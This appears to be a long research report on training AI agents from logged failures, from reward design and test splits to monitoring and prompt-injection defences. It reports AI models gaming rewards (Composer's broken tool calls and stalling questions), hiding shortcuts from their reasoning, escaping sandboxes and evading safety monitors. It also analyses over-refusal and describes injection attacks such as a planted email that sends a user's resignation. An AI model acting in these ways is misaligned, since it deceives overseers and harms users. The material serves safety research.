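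None of the three systems drew on failures from live use or aimed at serious misconduct. Dong and colleagues grouped errors by their wording, so two errors in the same group may have different causes. For the disk failure, the company could combine the approaches by keeping the rule that the model should find out what something is before destroying it, strengthening the temptation as the model improves, and moving the situation to email accounts, databases and photo libraries.

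### Whether practice carries over

The company needs its agent to behave better in the real product, which differs from any practice server. Experience at LinkedIn suggests that even a small difference can matter. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair*, Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 1,000 real cases in which a change to LinkedIn's code had failed to build. The full repair system was too slow for RL, so they made a simpler version that had the same tools but allowed only 30 steps instead of 50 and a single attempt at each error instead of a repeated cycle.

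Training in either the simple version or the full system mostly failed to carry over to the other, even though the code, the tools and the kinds of error were the same in both. RL in the simple version raised the success rate there from 17% to 24% on test cases, but the trained model did only slightly better than the original in the full system. A model fine-tuned on successful runs from the full system reached 12.3% there, close to the 15.1% of the much larger GPT-4.1, but did not improve in the simple version. The test set had only about 100 cases, so the exact figures are uncertain.

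*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* reports a broader experiment with five text-based environments: a shopping site, a search engine, a crafting game, a household and a simple grid world. The researchers trained a model in one environment at a time and tested it in all five. On average, the larger of their two models scored 41 points higher after training in the environment where it had trained and 3.4 points higher in the others.

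Individual results differed widely from the average. Practice with the search engine improved the score on the shopping site by 18 points, because both tasks reward precise searches. Practice in the grid world cut the shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3, because the grid world lists the available actions at every step and the model had come to depend on that list. The furniture shop could cause a similar problem. If a script reveals the backup in every variant, the model may learn to look for scripts and delete anything they don't mention. Some variants should put the evidence in a calendar entry or in the files themselves, and in others the model should be able to find out only by asking.

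A model trained on the shopping site and then on the crafting game scored slightly higher at crafting than one trained on crafting alone, and its shopping score barely changed. So a company can probably train a model on new kinds of failure without losing what it learned from earlier ones.

Targeted practice may also carry over to other tasks better than general practice. Kang and colleagues trained one model with TRACE for customer service and another directly on the customer-service benchmark, then tested both on the phone benchmark. TRACE raised the average score from 0.411 to 0.482, while direct training raised it to 0.430. Training with TRACE for the phone benchmark itself raised the score to 0.552, so TRACE training for customer service produced about half that gain. However, the number of perfectly completed tasks rose only from 19 to 20 out of 129.

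The company should therefore run the final test in the product's own software, with its real tools and instructions, even if training has to use a simpler setup.

### Keeping some failures out of training

The usual way to test a trained model is to set aside a random fifth of the tasks. Suppose the company makes 200 variants of each of its 38 sessions, or 7,600 tasks, and sets aside 1,520 at random. Nearly every test task will then share its plot and hidden clue with about 160 training tasks, so a model that had memorized the 38 stories could do very well.

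A fairer test keeps related tasks together, and the company can do this at several levels.

| How the company divides the cases | What a good test score shows |
|---|---|
| At random, by task | The model can handle new versions of sessions it has practised on |
| By original session | The lesson carries over to other customers with the same kind of failure |
| By failure family | The lesson carries over to failures with a different cause |
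| By date | The lesson still helps with failures that appeared after the training cases |

Researchers increasingly divide their data in this way. If banking tasks depended on the same policy documents, Wang and colleagues kept them on the same side of the split. Dong and colleagues split their tasks by environment, because tasks within one environment share a database and tools. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) goes further by training search agents in one fictional world and testing them in others that share no facts with it. Scores in the new worlds followed the same pattern as in the training world, so the agents had learned how to search and not just memorized the answers.

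Splitting by failure family gives the hardest of these tests. The company can train on the 21 sessions in which the agent never looked inside the folder, then test on the six in which it saw the risk and went ahead. The company has no strong reason to expect success, because learning to look doesn't help an agent that looks and deletes anyway. A poor result would show that the second family needs its own practice tasks. But once the company trains on those six sessions, it can no longer use them as a test, and it has few others.

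Splitting the cases by date comes closest to measuring how the model will handle next month's failures, because new customers arrive, tools change, and attackers adapt. Zhu and colleagues split their LinkedIn cases this way, training on the oldest 80%. When they went back to earlier repairs, 40% no longer worked, partly because the outside software the repairs relied on had changed. A company that wants to test on old failures should therefore save the exact versions of all the software involved.

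Even when test cases are properly separated from training cases, the test becomes less reliable if developers keep choosing whichever model scores best on it. They can avoid this by reserving a third set of cases for choosing between versions, so that the final test remains new to both the model and its developers.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the new model goes through 300 test runs without deleting a backup. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

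(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

For 300 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%, far above the rate of the original problem. The old agent deleted backups in 2 of every 100,000 sessions, so it would almost certainly have passed the same test on ordinary traffic. To rule out a rate of 2 per 100,000, the company needs 3/0.00002 = 150,000 clean runs.

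A model that has really improved could easily fail such a test. If the new model deletes backups half as often as the old one, the company should expect 1.5 deletions in 150,000 runs, and the chance of seeing none is only 22%. Someone would also have to review about 150 false alarms from the detector described earlier.

Testing only in situations where a backup is at risk takes far fewer runs. Suppose such situations arise in one session in 1,000 and the old agent deleted the backup in 2% of them, which gives the same overall rate as before, 2 per 100,000 sessions. Then 150 clean runs are enough to rule out the old rate, and 300 would lower the limit for ordinary traffic to 1 per 100,000.

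This shortcut works only if the test situations are typical of the risky situations customers bring. If the company builds them all from its 38 sessions, it will miss dangers it has never seen. In OpenAI's replay study, prompts chosen because they had caused earlier failures predicted overall failure rates poorly, and the same could happen here. A sensible compromise is to use a few hundred risky situations to check whether the training worked, and a large replay of ordinary traffic to look for unexpected problems.

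The 300 runs also have to be independent. Fifty attempts at each of six servers are not independent, because a model that handles a server well once will probably do so again. In the worst case, the company has tested only six situations, and six successes are compatible with failure in up to 39% of situations. One attempt at each of 300 different servers is therefore a far better use of the same computing time.

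### Testing for excessive refusal

An agent that never deletes anything would pass every test described so far, so the company also has to check that the new model still does the work customers ask for, including work that looks dangerous but is safe.

*HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can both complete possible tasks and stop on impossible ones. It starts with a task that an agent can complete, then changes the environment so that the same request has no valid solution. One automated check confirms that the change makes sense, and another looks for any remaining way to complete the task, because an agent that found one would deserve credit for it. The agent then attempts both versions and passes the pair only if it gets both right.

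Luo and colleagues used such pairs to improve the software around a model without changing its weights, so their results do not show what RL on the pairs would do. On 60 pairs from subject areas not used during development, the share of impossible tasks on which the agent correctly stopped rose from 61.7% to 83.3%. The share of possible tasks it completed also rose, from 68.3% to 76.7%, so the improvement in stopping did not come from stopping more often in general. The share of pairs it passed rose from 48.3% to 70.0%.

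In the disk case, the agent is always able to delete the folder, but whether it should depends on the server. Two servers could be almost identical, each with a full disk, the same request from Reyes and only one folder large enough to free the space needed. On one server, the folder holds the only backup, so the agent should leave it alone and explain the problem. On the other, a tested copy sits on a second disk and Reyes has said that old copies can go, so the agent should delete the folder. To pass the pair, the agent has to get both tasks right, which requires finding out which situation it is in. An agent that always deletes or always refuses gets half the individual tasks right but passes none of the pairs.

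Pairs are useful for training as well as testing, because they remove the reward for blanket refusal. The share of tasks that require refusal needs attention even when nobody intends to teach refusal. Of the 932 banking tasks that Wang and colleagues generated for fine-tuning, 580 required the agent to refuse something. In most of those, the customer then made another request, so the agent also practised moving on to useful work.

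Finally, the company should compare the old and new models on ordinary sessions unrelated to backups, and count refusals and unnecessary questions. Both are common enough to measure with far fewer runs than deletions require. If the new model interrupts even 1% more of all sessions, that is 20,000 extra interruptions for every 2 million sessions, or 500 for each of the 40 deletions it might prevent. Customers might accept 500 short questions to save one business's records, but probably not 500 refusals.

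## Setting the reward without teaching the model to hide

The company has a rebuilt server, many variants of it and a plan for testing the result, but it still needs a rule for scoring each attempt. The company can base the score on the final state of the environment, the agent's actions or the reactions of real users.

### Checking the result and grading the actions

The final state of an attempt is the easiest part to score reliably. A program can measure the free space in the container and try to restore the shop's database from the remaining backups. It should examine the files themselves and ignore the agent's account of them. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes a repair task whose reward came from reports about the work. After training, the reported score was close to its maximum, but the model repaired less than before.

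A good final state doesn't show how the agent reached it, though. In another task from *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, the reward measured real output, and the trained model produced more of it, partly by using resources without permission. In the disk case, an agent that deletes "archive_2" without checking first would get full reward on any server that has a second copy.

A grader has to read the trajectory to catch this. A language model can judge whether the agent inspected the folder before deleting it and whether its final message to Tom Reyes is true. But graders make mistakes, and a model in training can learn what they reward. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model also kept exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The company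 discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

The furniture shop needs both methods. A program should check everything it can, such as whether the data survived, and a language model should judge only the rest.

### A reward for the furniture shop

A first version of the reward could work like this:

- **1 point** if the agent frees the space without losing data or, where that is impossible, leaves the files alone and tells Reyes why.
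- **0 points** if it leaves the disk full although a safe solution existed.
- **−1 point** if it destroys the only copy of the shop's data.

An agent could score well under this reward by refusing every deletion. Suppose the folder holds the only backup on some servers, while on the others a tested copy exists and Reyes has approved the deletion. If an agent that investigates misjudges what it finds on, say, one server in ten, it averages 0.8 where the folder is the only backup and 0.9 where a copy exists. An agent that always refuses scores 1 on the first kind of server and 0 on the second.

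| Share of servers where the folder is the only backup | Agent that investigates | Agent that always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 1.00 |

If the company built its servers only from the logged deletions, the bottom row would apply, and training would teach the model to refuse. A harsher penalty makes this problem worse. With −4 points for lost data, refusing everything becomes the better strategy once about 64% of the servers hold the only backup, compared with about 82% under the original penalty.

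The agent could also satisfy the reward by keeping a file with the backup's name but not its contents, so the program should try to restore the database from that file. Or the agent could keep asking Reyes questions until he approves something. A small deduction for needless questions would discourage that, but a large one would encourage guessing.

### Learning from live users

Cursor, the company whose coding agent was involved in the PocketOS deletion, also trains its own coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor serves the current version to users, converts their responses into rewards, updates the weights and runs its usual tests. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the new version.

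The main advantage of training on live use is that nobody has to simulate the user, which Jackson and colleagues consider much harder than simulating the computer. In a comparison on live traffic, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. The gains were modest, but they show that the method works, at least for ordinary coding.

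Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to produce a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and because Composer lost nothing for code it didn't write, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Composer would have made far fewer edits if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward. This is much the same problem as the agent that refuses every deletion, but it occurred in a real product.

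Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are hard to cheat, so each attempted hack becomes a useful bug report. This is plausible when a developer sees the code at once, but less so when an agent deletes a backup. Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour. Reyes would thank the agent for the free space that day, and might not look for the backup until months later. Training on his reaction would reward the deletion. It would also be hard to learn from two deletions per 100,000 sessions, because rewards from live use are noisy even for common behaviour. The company could still use live reactions to test whether a more careful agent annoys its customers.

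### What happens when the reward is wrong

Cursor could correct its mistakes because it noticed them. Anthropic tested what can happen when such mistakes go unnoticed by deliberately training an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that a model could cheat in. A model had already cheated in some of these during a real training run, and reviewers had found the others vulnerable.

The resulting model was strongly motivated to score well and willing to do harm to achieve it. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox and attacked systems belonging to its developer and to outsiders. It tampered with its own reward, gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved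 to the same degree.

The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the training caused the change. It doesn't show how much cheating an ordinary training run can tolerate, because a normal mix of environments contains far fewer faulty ones. Another language model simulated all the tool results, so the model may have behaved differently than it would on real systems.

But faulty environments are common enough to matter. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and in April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and it reinstated the flagged environments only after repairs. A 10% fault rate among the company's 7,600 disk tasks would mean 760 faulty tasks.

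Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A reviewer who has seen many false alarms will probably expect another, so the company should also have a second person check a sample of the dismissals.

### When concealment pays

Even a reward that penalizes misconduct can go wrong if the monitor misses some of it. Suppose Reyes's server has a second copy of the backup, and testing it takes a long time. The agent skips the test, tells him that the copy works and deletes the folder. Suppose this earns 1 point more than honest work, and costs 4 points if a monitor catches it. If the monitor catches a share *d* of such cases, then

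expected gain from misconduct = 1 − 4*d*

The expected gain from misconduct is −1 at a 50% chance of detection and +0.6 at a 10% chance. It is zero at 25%, so misconduct raises the expected reward only when the chance of detection is lower than that.

Now suppose the model makes eight attempts. Four are honest, three contain misconduct that the monitor catches half the time, and one contains misconduct that it catches 10% of the time. Relative to honest work, the three kinds of attempt score 0, −1 and +0.6 on average, and the group's average is −0.3. Under the simple form of GRPO, the honest attempts get +0.3, the obvious misconduct −0.7 and the well-hidden misconduct +0.9. Training therefore encourages both honesty and concealment, and the penalty seems to be working because the number of flags falls.

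Once the obvious misconduct is gone, a group of seven honest attempts and one with hidden misconduct has an average reward of 0.075. Each honest attempt now gets −0.075 and the hidden one gets +0.525, so training works against honesty. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) compares this to antimicrobial resistance. The rarer the hidden form is at first, the longer it takes to spread, so a penalty can seem successful for some time before it fails.

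Hochberg's own mathematical model helps to show where concealment is most likely. In it, a caught cheat loses its reward but pays no further fine. Honest work has a cost *e*, cheating has a cost *k*, and hiding it costs a further *c*. The monitor catches open cheating with probability *d*ₒ and hidden cheating with probability *d*ₖ. The payoffs of cheating are

open cheating = 1 − *d*ₒ − *k*

hidden cheating = 1 − *d*ₖ − *c* − *k*

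Hiding therefore yields more reward than cheating openly whenever *d*ₒ − *d*ₖ is greater than *c*. Whether it also yields more reward than honest work depends on the task. The table uses invented values: *e* = 0.10, *k* = *c* = 0.05, *d*ₒ = 0.50 and *d*ₖ = 0.10.

| What the agent does | Payoff on a solvable task | Payoff on an impossible task |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.90 | 0 |
| Cheats openly | 0.45 | 0.45 |
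| Cheats and hides it | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The penalty works on solvable tasks, where honest work now earns the most reward. On impossible tasks, it only moves the agent from open to hidden cheating, and with these values the monitor would have to catch over 90% of hidden cheating to prevent that. An agent unsure whether a task was solvable would choose to hide its cheating if it thought the chance that the task was impossible was more than 11%. This is another reason to make sure that every rebuilt server either has a legitimate solution or rewards the agent for saying that there is none.

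A larger penalty is an unreliable fix. In the simpler example, a penalty above 10 points would deter misconduct that the monitor catches 10% of the time. But it would also punish honest attempts that the monitor wrongly flags, and Hochberg shows that a larger penalty can work only if the monitor flags hidden cheating more often than honest work. The developer also can't easily choose the right size, because they can't tell from the monitor's flags how much misconduct it misses.

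*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion and extends it to how a model reasons. If breaking a safety rule increases the average reward, training can favour treating the rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what the developer wants. It can also favour convenient excuses, even if nobody scores the reasoning. This would fit the biased reasoning in Anthropic's security incidents, but not the decline of such excuses during Mythos 5's training.

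These results are theoretical and depend on the model trying hidden misconduct at least occasionally. Some experimental evidence supports them. Hochberg cites work by Baker and colleagues in which a second model monitored a reasoning model and triggered a penalty whenever it detected cheating. After prolonged training, the reasoning model still cheated but no longer revealed its intent.

### Whether training corrects the motive

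A more general argument against training on detected misconduct is that it can make undetected misconduct more likely. Suppose a training process is equally likely to produce any of 100 models. Fifty behave well, 40 misbehave in ways the monitor detects, and 10 misbehave in ways it misses. If the developer rejects every model the monitor flags, 60 remain. The chance of getting a good model rises from 50% to 83%, but the chance of getting one that misbehaves undetected also rises, from 10% to 17%, and the developer has no warning signs left to investigate.

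The reply is that training changes a model instead of just accepting or rejecting it. A model that practises checking what a folder contains may come to care whether it destroys someone's data, and would then also behave well when nobody is watching. If training turned all 40 visible offenders into good models, there would be 90 good models and 10 hidden offenders, so the risk of getting a hidden offender would be no higher than before. That risk would fall if training also reformed some of the hidden offenders.

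Much therefore depends on whether the model learns to behave well in general or only when it expects a penalty. Both would earn the same score wherever the monitor works. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) gives reasons to expect either. Behaving well everywhere is simpler, because the model never has to work out whether anyone will notice, and training may favour simple solutions. But models can already recognize many tests, and training may make use of that ability.

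*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that sees it could fake its way past a set of software tests, decides that a grader would probably catch it, and solves the task properly. The developer gets the desired result, but the model would lose its reason for solving the task properly if the grader were removed. OpenAI calls this *reward-seeking*, meaning that a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. It reports that several frontier models reasoned explicitly about their graders during training without special prompting, which makes the worry realistic.

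Anthropic found that environments designed to teach alignment can substantially reduce both reward hacking and reward-seeking, which supports the hopeful view. Whether the risk is acceptable also depends on how much harm the model could do. If the failure is careless deletion, a large increase in the chance of a good model probably justifies a small increase in the chance of a hidden problem. That tradeoff is much worse for a model that could break into other companies' systems.

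### Google's accidental penalty

Models often mention their misconduct openly in their chain of thought, so it is tempting to penalize that reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions over the course of training, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. Judged only by its reasoning, the model would have seemed much improved. The share of hacks that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

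If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, there would have been 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the fall in hacking-related words would then have come from the model writing less about its shortcuts, and none from it taking fewer shortcuts.

This was a small run and not part of any production model. In a similar Google run where the penalty was determined without access to the reasoning, the model discussed hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop discussing them in the first run.

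Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. In spring 2026 it found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the model's chain of thought, and it has since added technical safeguards. A company that rebuilds logged failures could easily do the same, because the logs contain the old agent's reasoning and a grader that receives the whole trajectory will read the new agent's reasoning too. The company should remove the reasoning before the grader sees the attempt. Training can still affect the reasoning indirectly, since the same weights produce both the reasoning and the graded output, but it will no longer directly reward the model for leaving things out of its reasoning.

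### Rewarding honest reports

A developer can reward a model for revealing more instead of penalizing what it reveals. OpenAI's 2025 work on *confessions* does this with RL. According to *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026), the model confesses after giving its main answer, and the reward for the confession is independent of the reward for the answer.

Keeping the task score separate from the honesty score is essential. Suppose the agent falsely tells Reyes that it tested the second copy, and the task grader accepts the claim and awards 1 point. A separate grader then asks the agent whether it broke any rules, and awards 1 point for a true answer. The agent earns 2 points if it admits the lie, and 1 if it denies the lie and the second grader marks the denial as false. If an admission also cancelled the task score, admitting the lie would earn only 1 point,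 while a denial that the second grader accepted would earn 2.

The drawback is that the lie still earns its point. A confession reveals misconduct to the developer but doesn't make it less likely, so the developer has to use the information some other way, such as by repairing the environment. If the grader doesn't check confessions carefully, the model might also learn to confess to everything, much as Mythos Preview learned to add disclaimers.

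Lee and colleagues trained models to report misconduct while it was happening. They created 45 artificial environments in which the agent had instructions to pursue a hidden side task, and added a call to a reporting tool wherever the agent worked on that task. They then fine-tuned three models on about 400 pairs of example trajectories each, without using RL.

They measured how often an agent succeeded at a hidden task without anyone detecting it:

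undetected success = P(success) × P(undetected, given success)

In 15 new environments, the rate fell from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1, from 33% to 14% for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 41% to 9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models almost never reported themselves when they had done nothing wrong. Many of the attacks they did report were hard to detect from outside, and a strong monitor with a 5% false alarm rate missed 38% to 46% of the reported attacks.

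Training GPT-4.1 to ignore the hidden instructions cut the rate at which it followed harmless system instructions from 97% to 4%, because it learned to ignore anything that looked like a side task. Self-reporting avoided this side effect because it wasn't meant to change what the model did.

The reports were less reliable against an opponent who knew about the defence and kept adjusting the agent's instructions, although combining them with a monitor helped. The training carried over to cases where the agent misbehaved without being instructed to. But a model can report only what it recognizes as wrong, such as deciding to skip a test and lie about it. In the disk case, an agent that honestly mistook the backup for rubbish would have nothing to report.

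Developers can also reward an agent for reporting that a task is impossible. In Hochberg's model, this can remove the advantage of concealment if the reward is larger than what hidden cheating earns. With the values used above, hidden cheating earns 0.80, so a reward of 0.90 for reporting would be enough on a task the agent knows to be impossible. The developer also has to check some reports and withhold the reward for false ones, or the agent might give up on solvable tasks.

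Checking more reports isn't always better. If the developer checks half of them, an agent that estimates a 50% chance that the task is impossible has an expected reward of only about 0.68 for a report, and does better by cheating and hiding it. If the developer checks one in eight, the same agent's expected reward for a report is 0.84. At that rate, honest work on a task it knows it can solve still has an expected reward of 0.90, compared with 0.79 for a false report. The figures depend on the invented values, and Hochberg assumes that checks are never wrong. But it seems right that an honest agent that is unsure should not lose much by saying so.

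OpenAI is moving in this direction. According to Hochberg, its expanded graders also give credit when a model recognizes that a task is broken, asks for clarification or stops safely. On the furniture shop's server, an agent would get full marks for telling Reyes it can't free enough space without deleting his only backup.

### Keeping some detectors out of training

If every detector affects the reward, the developer has no independent way to tell whether misconduct has stopped or become hidden. Hochberg reports that OpenAI therefore leaves an attempt's reward unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag it, and keeps the attempt in training. Anthropic likewise modified the classifier that blocks sandbox escapes during RL, so as not to give the model a reason to evade it.

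This protects the detector, but flagged misconduct can go on earning reward. It makes sense only if someone uses the flags to repair the environment, so that cheating no longer earns reward whether or not a monitor detects it. Hochberg finds that removing the reward in this way doesn't favour concealment. Even then, developers tend to repair the flaws that their monitors reveal, and may leave the others in place.

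A company can check whether a penalty worked by using a second monitor that played no part in training. Suppose the training monitor flags 8% of attempts at first and 1% at the end, while the second monitor starts at 9%. If the second monitor's rate also falls to 1%, the misconduct has probably declined. If it still flags 7%, the model has probably switched to misconduct that the training monitor misses. The comparison works only if the second monitor is better at catching hidden misconduct and stays equally accurate throughout. The company must also avoid choosing the version of the model that the second monitor flags least, because that would be another way of training against that monitor.

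Such monitors may become less useful over time. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that RL can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning, and that some other advances help models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. They expect the chain of thought to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable, though their measures are imperfect. A company whose only independent check is a monitor of written reasoning could therefore lose that check even if it never trains on the monitor's results.

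Another approach uses the flags in training without penalizing the flagged attempts. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) propose GRAFT, which directs what the model learns from flagged attempts into a separate adapter. The developer removes the adapter after training, which ideally removes the tendency to cheat as well. In their experiments, this could prevent even hacks that the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the intended task.

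The experiments used only small models and simple monitors. The full paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), also describes ways the method can fail. Unflagged attempts train both the adapter and the rest of the model, so removing the adapter may also remove useful skills, and sometimes the cheating remains. A developer with several monitors can use some for penalties and others for GRAFT. For the disk task, the company should keep at least one more monitor that it uses for neither, and have people check a sample of the agent's messages to Reyes against the commands it ran.

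## Evidence from training on past attacks

The deleted backup was an accident, but training on a logged attack has to hold up against attackers who adapt.

Suppose the company finds that instructions hidden in an email led its agent to send a customer's database to a stranger. It trains the next model on the record of that session and wants to know whether the training worked. A *same-attack* test uses old attacks or new ones made by the same method. A *variant* test disguises the attack differently or moves it to a new kind of task. In an *adaptive* test, a person or program attacks the trained model itself and keeps adjusting the attack based on the model's responses. These tests usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their goal.

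Most of the recorded attacks in this research come from *red-teaming*, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses, and few come from real criminals.

### Learning from one example of each attack

A developer may have only one record of a new attack. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a defence built from so little data can work. It studied *jailbreaks*, in which a user tries to get harmful answers that a model would normally refuse. The researchers started with one successful example of each of six types of jailbreak. A language model then made 1,000 attempts to imitate each type, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers added ordinary requests and trained a filter on the full set to screen each request before it reaches the main model.

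The filter cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and the success rate of unseen variants by a factor of more than 15. It hardly increased refusals of harmless requests. Most of the benefit depended on the imitations. When the researchers trained the filter on the examples alone, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% when they used all the imitations. A simpler defence, which looked for telltale patterns in the text, also did well against the same types of attack but became much less effective against variants than the filter did.

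These results are from 2024 and concern a filter, not the main model's weights. Peng and colleagues did not test an attacker who studied the filter and tried to evade it, though they acknowledge that one might succeed. Their approach assumes that the developer notices a new attack quickly and that each successful attack does little harm in the meantime.

### When the attacker adapts

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The researchers adjusted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, RL and a contest with over 500 people, and broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

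Three of the 12 defenses relied on training a model with attacks prepared in advance. Against one of them, Meta-SecAlign, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but attacks succeeded 96% of the time when the attacker adapted. The other two defenses failed in every case. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training helped only if the developer kept producing new attacks against the model during training.

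The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power and many attempts, as is standard in security research. Their results are therefore better evidence of what a determined attacker can do than of what a typical one will do.

Even a modest change to an old attack can help it succeed. In *CoDeL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 known prompt injections to make them less conspicuous, while keeping their goals and targets. Successes rose from 3 to 10 against Meta-SecAlign and from 7 to 16 against a filter called PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack beat PIGuard 71% of the time. Both defences did worse against variants than against the original attacks, and worst against an adaptive attacker, though the exact rates are uncertain with only 48 attacks and the two teams used different set-ups.

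### Fine-tuning Gemini on attacks

*Adversarial fine-tuning* trains a model to give good responses to attacks that fooled it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used it on Gemini 2.5. In the tests, an attacker plants text in an email or calendar entry, hoping the assistant will read it and send out private data, such as the user's passport number.

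The researchers invented conversations involving many tools and kinds of private data. Automated attackers then found thousands of planted texts that worked. For each one, the researchers produced a response in which the model ignored the planted text and did what the user had asked. They trained Gemini to imitate these responses and also used reinforcement learning. The conversations were all synthetic, so this is evidence about reusing red-team records, not customers' logs.

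The researchers tested both models on 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, involving five tools that they had left out of the fine-tuning. The same attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

They then ran the automated attacks directly against Gemini 2.5. The strongest attack succeeded 53.6% of the time with email, which had been part of the training, down from 99.8% for Gemini 2.0. The strongest attack with the calendar, which had not been part of the training, succeeded 94.6% of the time, down from 100%. Success rates fell more for weaker attackers, and the average fall across all six comparisons was 47 percentage points. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

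The training didn't make the strongest attacks slower to find, either. The attacker needed about 2,160 queries to Gemini 2.5 in each setting, compared with 2,700 and 4,320 for Gemini 2.0. Because the researchers used the same search methods to create the training attacks and the test attacks, an attacker with a new method might do even better.

In the calendar test, adding a warning not to reveal private information was much simpler than adversarial fine-tuning and gave more protection. With the warning alone, the strongest attack succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0. When the warning was combined with fine-tuning, the figure was 6.2%. However, the warning could also stop an assistant from sharing private information when users want it to.

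### Training against an attacker that keeps improving

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-Red*, a paper from OpenAI, that models quickly overfit to collections of red-team and real-world attacks because the collections are small. The alternative is to use an automated attacker that keeps finding new attacks as the model improves.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this approach for Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can act for the user. OpenAI used RL to train a language model as the attacker. The attacker generates a prompt injection, tests it on a simulated browser agent, and revises it based on the agent's response. When the attacker finds a new class of attack that works, OpenAI trains the Atlas agent against it and releases the improved version. In one example, the agent was supposed to write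 an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email caused it to send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead.

OpenAI says it can also imitate techniques it observes in real attacks and feed them into the same process. This is close to training on logged attacks, but OpenAI gives no before-and-after success rates.

OpenAI has also reused red-team findings from outsiders. After AISI reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities, the company gave some of its classifiers focused training. It also used a set of jailbreaks that AISI had found, both to improve its monitoring and to measure it. A good score on that set would show only that the monitoring had learned to catch those jailbreaks.

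The GPT-Red project gives the most detailed results. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker, GPT-Red, alongside several defending models. Each round of training works roughly like this:

1. The system picks an ordinary task, a defender, a harmful goal and a place where outside content enters, such as an email or a web page.
2. The attacker tries out ideas on the defender and submits its best attack.
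3. Automated checks reject any attack that a real outsider could not have carried out.
4. The defender continues its task from the point where it reads the attack.
5. The attacker earns reward if the attack works, and the defender earns reward for resisting it and finishing the user's task.
6. RL updates both models.

Because the defender starts from a prefix, a developer could presumably begin some rounds from logged sessions. In a smaller experiment, defenders became more robust when the attacker was also being trained than when its weights stayed fixed. Using several defenders also helped, because an attacker that faced only one tended to converge on a narrow class of attacks.

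This approach depends on an automated attacker that is at least as good as the real ones. In 2025, automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selection of Nasr and colleagues' tests, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. OpenAI's project summary, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that by July 2026 GPT-Red could break GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a public contest, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. GPT-Red also persuaded an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to sell an expensive item for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

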